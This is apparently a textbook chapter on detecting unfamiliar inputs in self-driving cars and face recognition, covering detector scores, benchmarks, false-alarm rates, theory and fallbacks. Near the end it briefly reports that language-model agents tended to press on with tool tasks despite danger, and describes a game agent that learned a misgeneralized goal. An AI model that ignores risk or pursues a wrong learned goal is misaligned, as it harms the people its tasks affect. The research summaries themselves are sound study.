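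## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while the system runs

No simulation or hazard list is complete, so cars and phones will still receive inputs that nobody planned for. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag such inputs as they arrive by measuring how much they differ from the training examples. The system can then switch to a fallback, such as slowing down or requiring a passcode.

### Why a classifier can be confident about a horse

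The toll-gate classifier in the first section labelled a woman on a horse "motorcycle". A typical neural network computes a raw score for each category, which can be any number, and converts the scores z₁ to z_K into probabilities with the *softmax* formula:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The classifier divides each score's exponential by the total of the exponentials, so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the horse gets raw scores of 4 for motorcycle, 0.5 for car and −1 for truck. The exponentials are 54.6, 1.6 and 0.4, so the classifier gives "motorcycle" a probability of about 96%. That figure means only that the horse looks more like a motorcycle than like a car or a truck.

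Suppose a real motorcycle gets scores of 9, 5.5 and 4. Each score is 5 higher than the horse's corresponding score, so each exponential is about 148 times as large. This factor cancels in the division, and the probability is again 96%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it random noise. The network assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it predicted.

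### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

These probabilities can still help rank inputs, because real digits usually got even higher ones. When Hendrycks and Gimpel compared a random digit with a random noise image, the digit had the higher top probability 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The simplest detector flags any input whose top probability, called the *maximum softmax score*, is below a threshold. It needs almost no extra computing, but it cannot separate the horse from the motorcycle above.

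The *energy score* keeps the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards:

E = −ln(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The horse has an energy of −4.0 and the motorcycle −9.0, so a detector that flags anything above −6 would catch the horse. The detector would miss an unfamiliar object that got a high raw score for some category.

A detector can also use features, the list of numbers that the network computes from an image before it computes raw scores. Engineers record the average features of each category and how much its members vary, then flag images that are far from every average. They often measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which also appeared in adaptive stress testing. The method works only if the network has learned features that distinguish the new object from the known categories. A network that recognises motorcycles by their narrow shape might compute similar features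 for the horse, and the detector would then miss it.

Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much their answers differ. The networks usually agree on familiar images because they learned the same labels, but training did not teach them to agree on unfamiliar ones. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one, and networks trained on the same data can still make the same mistake.

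### Results on road scenes

Most tests on road scenes use segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) Built *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark with two tasks, and kept the correct answers private so that developers could not tune their methods to them. The anomaly task has 100 photographs with objects outside the 19 categories of Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes. The obstacle task has 327 photographs and covers only objects lying on the road, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps.

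Researchers usually report two measures. *Average precision* (AP) summarises what share of the flagged pixels are truly anomalous as the threshold loosens, and a perfect detector scores 100%. *FPR95* is the share of normal pixels that a detector flags when it is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, compared their own method, LARAD, with earlier ones:

| Method | Anomalies: AP | Anomalies: FPR95 | Obstacles: AP | Obstacles: FPR95 |
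|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1% | 40.8% | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| MultiShiftSeg (2024) | 91.9% | 4.9% | 95.3% | 0.07% |
| UEM (2025) | 95.6% | 4.7% | 94.4% | 0.1% |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 85.6% | 7.7% | 94.5% | 0.05% |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9% | 54.3% | 88.9% | 0.3% |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.07% |

Scores rose sharply between 2022 and 2024 but have barely changed since. The best AP on anomalies in 2026 is only 0.3 points higher than the best in 2024, and a 2024 method still has the highest AP on obstacles.

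The ranking also depends on the photographs. PixOOD does poorly on the anomaly task, but on real small obstacles in the older Fishyscapes benchmark it reaches an AP of 93.6%, compared with 77.8% for LARAD. *OoDDINO* (2025) also gives Fishyscapes results for some simpler detectors. On the same obstacles, the maximum softmax score reaches 40% and Mahalanobis distance 57%. PEBAL, an energy-based method that trains on objects pasted into street scenes, reaches 92% on pasted objects but only 59% on real ones, perhaps because it partly learned to detect pasting.

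*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises such benchmarks for including too little variety in weather and scenery. Chan and colleagues had collected 85 more photographs, taken at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of their main results because they differed too much from the rest.

Speed also matters. LARAD takes 0.07 seconds per image on a powerful desktop graphics card, while four other methods in Mu and colleagues' comparison take between 0.18 and 0.37 seconds on different hardware. A car at 45 mph travels 1.5 m while LARAD processes an image and 7.4 m while the slowest method does.

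### Checking a scene with words

The vision-language models that developers use to detect masks can also compare part of a road scene with a written description. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) uses one called CLIP. A segmentation network outlines the road, and the software treats each gap in the road surface as a suspicious patch. CLIP then compares the patch with 19 phrases for ordinary things, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If CLIP gives any of these phrases a probability above 80%, the software treats the patch as harmless. Otherwise, it marks the patch as an anomaly.

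CLIP's probabilities also come from a softmax, so a strange object can still match an ordinary phrase by default. Yan and Elger can add broad phrases such as "something unusual in a driving scene" to give the model the "none of these" option that the toll gate lacked. The check can still fail for ordinary things in dangerous places. For example, an overturned car matches "car" well, so the software might not flag it.

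Larger models can describe the whole scene in a sentence, such as "a mattress is sliding off the truck ahead." This gives the planner more information than an anomaly score, but the model may describe an object that isn't there or omit the one that matters. Writing the sentence also takes time, and a car at 45 mph travels 20 m every second. Written descriptions are therefore better suited to a flooded street or a parade than to a falling mattress.

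### Why nearly every alarm is false

Suppose one camera frame in 100,000 contains something truly new. A detector catches 95% of these frames and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 10 million frames, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Novel frames | 95 | 5 |
| Ordinary frames | 499,995 | 9,499,905 |

Only about one alarm in 5,300 is real. At ten frames a second, the car would get a false alarm every two seconds. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary frame in 100,000.

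Benchmark scores can hide this problem. Every photograph in the anomaly task of *SegmentMeIfYouCan* contains an anomaly, and about 14% of all pixels are anomalous. If a detector with the same 95% and 5% rates ran on these photographs, about three quarters of the pixels it flagged would be anomalous.

*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports a more realistic test, using 193.9 million lidar points from real roads, of which 87,499 belonged to unexpected objects. When set to catch 95% of those points, the detector also flagged 20.55 million normal ones, or about 250 for every correct one and more than 10,000 per scan. This does not mean 250 false alarms per object, because software can group neighbouring points and ignore isolated ones.

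Tracking over time can help a lot if the detector's errors are independent from frame to frame. Suppose the detector flags 95% of frames that show a novel object and 5% of ordinary frames, and the car reacts only when five frames in a row are flagged. The detector then catches 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the novel objects that stay in view for all five frames, and wrongly flags 0.05⁵ of the ordinary five-frame stretches, about one in 3 million. If one stretch in 100,000 shows a novel object throughout, 96% of the alarms are real.

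In practice, false flags tend to persist, because a shadow that fools the detector in one frame is still there in the next. If each false flag has a 90% chance of recurring in the following frame, only about one alarm in 4,200 is real, hardly better than without tracking. Waiting for five frames also takes up to half a second, in which a car at 45 mph travels 10 m.

A second sensor has the same limitation. If a camera and a lidar each had the 95% and 5% rates and made independent errors, and the system required both to raise an alarm, about one in 280 alarms would be real. The system would also miss anything that only one of them can detect, such as oil on the road.

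Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on how much a second sensor contributes, although they blend camera and lidar data instead of requiring an alarm from each. Their full system lowers FPR95 to 10.6%, from 34.9% for the original lidar detector. Most of that improvement came from retraining the lidar part, which reached 12.9% on its own. A version with learned numbers in place of the camera images reached 10.7%, so the images barely reduced false alarms at this setting. They improved average precision more clearly, from 33.5% to 35.7%.

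### What theory permits

Better engineering cannot remove all of these errors. Suppose the toll gate's training photographs include no three-wheeled cars, and one arrives. The toll authority may consider it a car that the sample missed, or a separate category. The photographs are the same in both cases, so a detector that learns only from them must give the same answer and will be wrong in one.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove theorems about when a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They call detection *learnable* if some method's expected error approaches the lowest achievable as training examples accumulate, for every combination of known and novel inputs under consideration. Detection is not learnable if those combinations are unrestricted, because known and novel inputs can overlap, and it can remain unlearnable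 even when overlap is ruled out. They found conditions that make detection learnable, such as when novel images clearly differ from the known ones in both content and style, but they conclude that no single method will work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give a more hopeful result under the stronger assumption that every novel input is more than a fixed distance τ from every known one. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example then never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows.

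A preset number of examples can be enough only if the known inputs also fit inside a bounded region. Even then, covering every combination of 20 features that each span ten steps of length τ could take 10²⁰ examples. Developers also cannot measure τ for objects that nobody has encountered.

A team that included the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich took a different approach. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, use a clean set of known items and an unlabelled set that also contains some novel ones. They assume that someone knows the novel share α, or at least an upper limit on it. Let F₀(x) be the share of clean items with an anomaly score of at most x, and Fₘ(x) the same share for the mixed set. The share of novel items with a score of at most x is then

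Fₐ(x) = (Fₘ(x) − (1 − α)F₀(x)) / α

Suppose 10% of the mixed items are novel (α = 10%), and 90% of clean items and 81.5% of mixed items score below a threshold. Known items below the threshold then make up 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the mixed set. The share of novel items below the threshold, Fₐ, is therefore (0.815 − 0.81)/0.1, or 5%. The threshold flags 95% of novel items and 10% of known items, without anyone having labelled a novel item.

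These shares are estimates, so the guarantee requires enough data. Each set needs more than

n = ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

items, where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails and ε is the additional share of novel items that the detector may miss because the samples are finite. If both are 5%, an α of 10% requires about 315,000 items. An α of one in 100,000 requires about 35 trillion, which one car recording ten frames a second would take 110,000 years to collect. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the formula asks for more data than necessary, but even a thousandth of that number would take one car 110 years.

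The guarantee also assumes that future novel items come from the same source as those in the mixed set. That may be reasonable for the team's example, a survey of freshwater insects, but less so for a fleet that enters a new city. Liu and colleagues say that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary. It does not limit false alarms either, which ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% on six standard datasets. When the team overestimated α by up to one percentage point, the false-alarm rate rose by between 1 and 34 points.

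### Choosing a fallback

With so many false alarms, the response has to be cheap. If an alarm is real with probability p, responding is worthwhile when

p × (harm avoided if it is real) > (1 − p) × (harm caused if it is false)

If only one alarm in 5,300 is real, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the harm avoided in the real case is at least about 5,300 times the harm caused by each response. Easing off the accelerator might meet that standard, but braking hard in traffic probably would not. Uber's one-second delay on emergency braking was a poor way to handle false alarms. A car can instead slow slightly at the first alarm and brake harder only as the evidence grows.

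Dietterich, interviewed in *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World* (Creighton, 2018), suggests "removing energy from the system" as a general rule. For a car this usually means slowing down and pulling off the road. He adds that stopping isn't always best. If the unfamiliar thing is a blanket of snow on an icy day, braking could make the car skid, or the driver behind might be unable to stop. Pulling over can also be dangerous, as it was when a Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it.

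A phone has a much better fallback than a car because it can ask for a passcode. Entering the passcode takes a few seconds, nothing is moving, and the passcode works even when face recognition has failed completely. A car often has to find a safe place to stop using the same cameras and software that just processed the unfamiliar input.

Remote staff can supply some of the judgement the system lacks, but only if alarms are rare. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 raises one alarm per hour, and each alarm takes 30 seconds to answer, the work occupies 25 people. At one alarm per car per minute, it occupies 1,500. Remote staff can also give wrong answers, as a Waymo worker did about a school bus.

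In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues tested a similar fallback for language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email. They found that agents tended to keep going even when there was danger. They then added an instruction telling the agents they could quit, and should if they could not rule out negative consequences. Average safety rose by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03.

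That is a good improvement for a few lines of text. But these averages do not show how often an agent still did something dangerous, and the model has to detect a risk before it can quit. Quitting halfway through a task can also do harm, for example if an agent has cancelled a patient's appointment but not yet booked the new one.

### When the input looks familiar

All four detectors check whether an input looks unusual, but an input that looks familiar can still require the system to behave in an unfamiliar way. For example, a construction worker holding up a stop sign looks much like a pedestrian with a hand on a fixed one, but may require a different response from a car. Face recognition similarly needs separate attack detectors because a good mask looks like a face.

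Mu and colleagues point out that detectors trained on strange-looking objects can miss a traffic cone or a trash bin in the middle of a lane, because both are common at the roadside. They made more than 6,000 training images by moving ordinary background objects onto the road. Adding these images raised the LARAD detector's average precision on another set of road photographs from 92.1% to 94.1%. LARAD still flagged a carriage and some distant mountains by mistake, and the approach required someone to anticipate misplaced objects.

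In the video game CoinRun, the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand wall, so a program could learn to run to the wall instead. When the coin is somewhere else, every object on the screen is still familiar, but running to the wall is wrong. In research that began with *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Danesh and colleagues found that sophisticated out-of-distribution detectors were ineffective at catching this failure. They got better results from a simple rule that the program should ask for help if it has spent a while on a level without solving it.

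That rule checks the program's progress instead of the picture. A car could similarly compare where its software predicted a person would be with where the person went. In Tempe, Herzberg repeatedly moved differently from what the software had predicted. Checks like this work only after a prediction has failed, which may be too late. The Cruise car's wheel check, for example, stopped the dragging only after several seconds.
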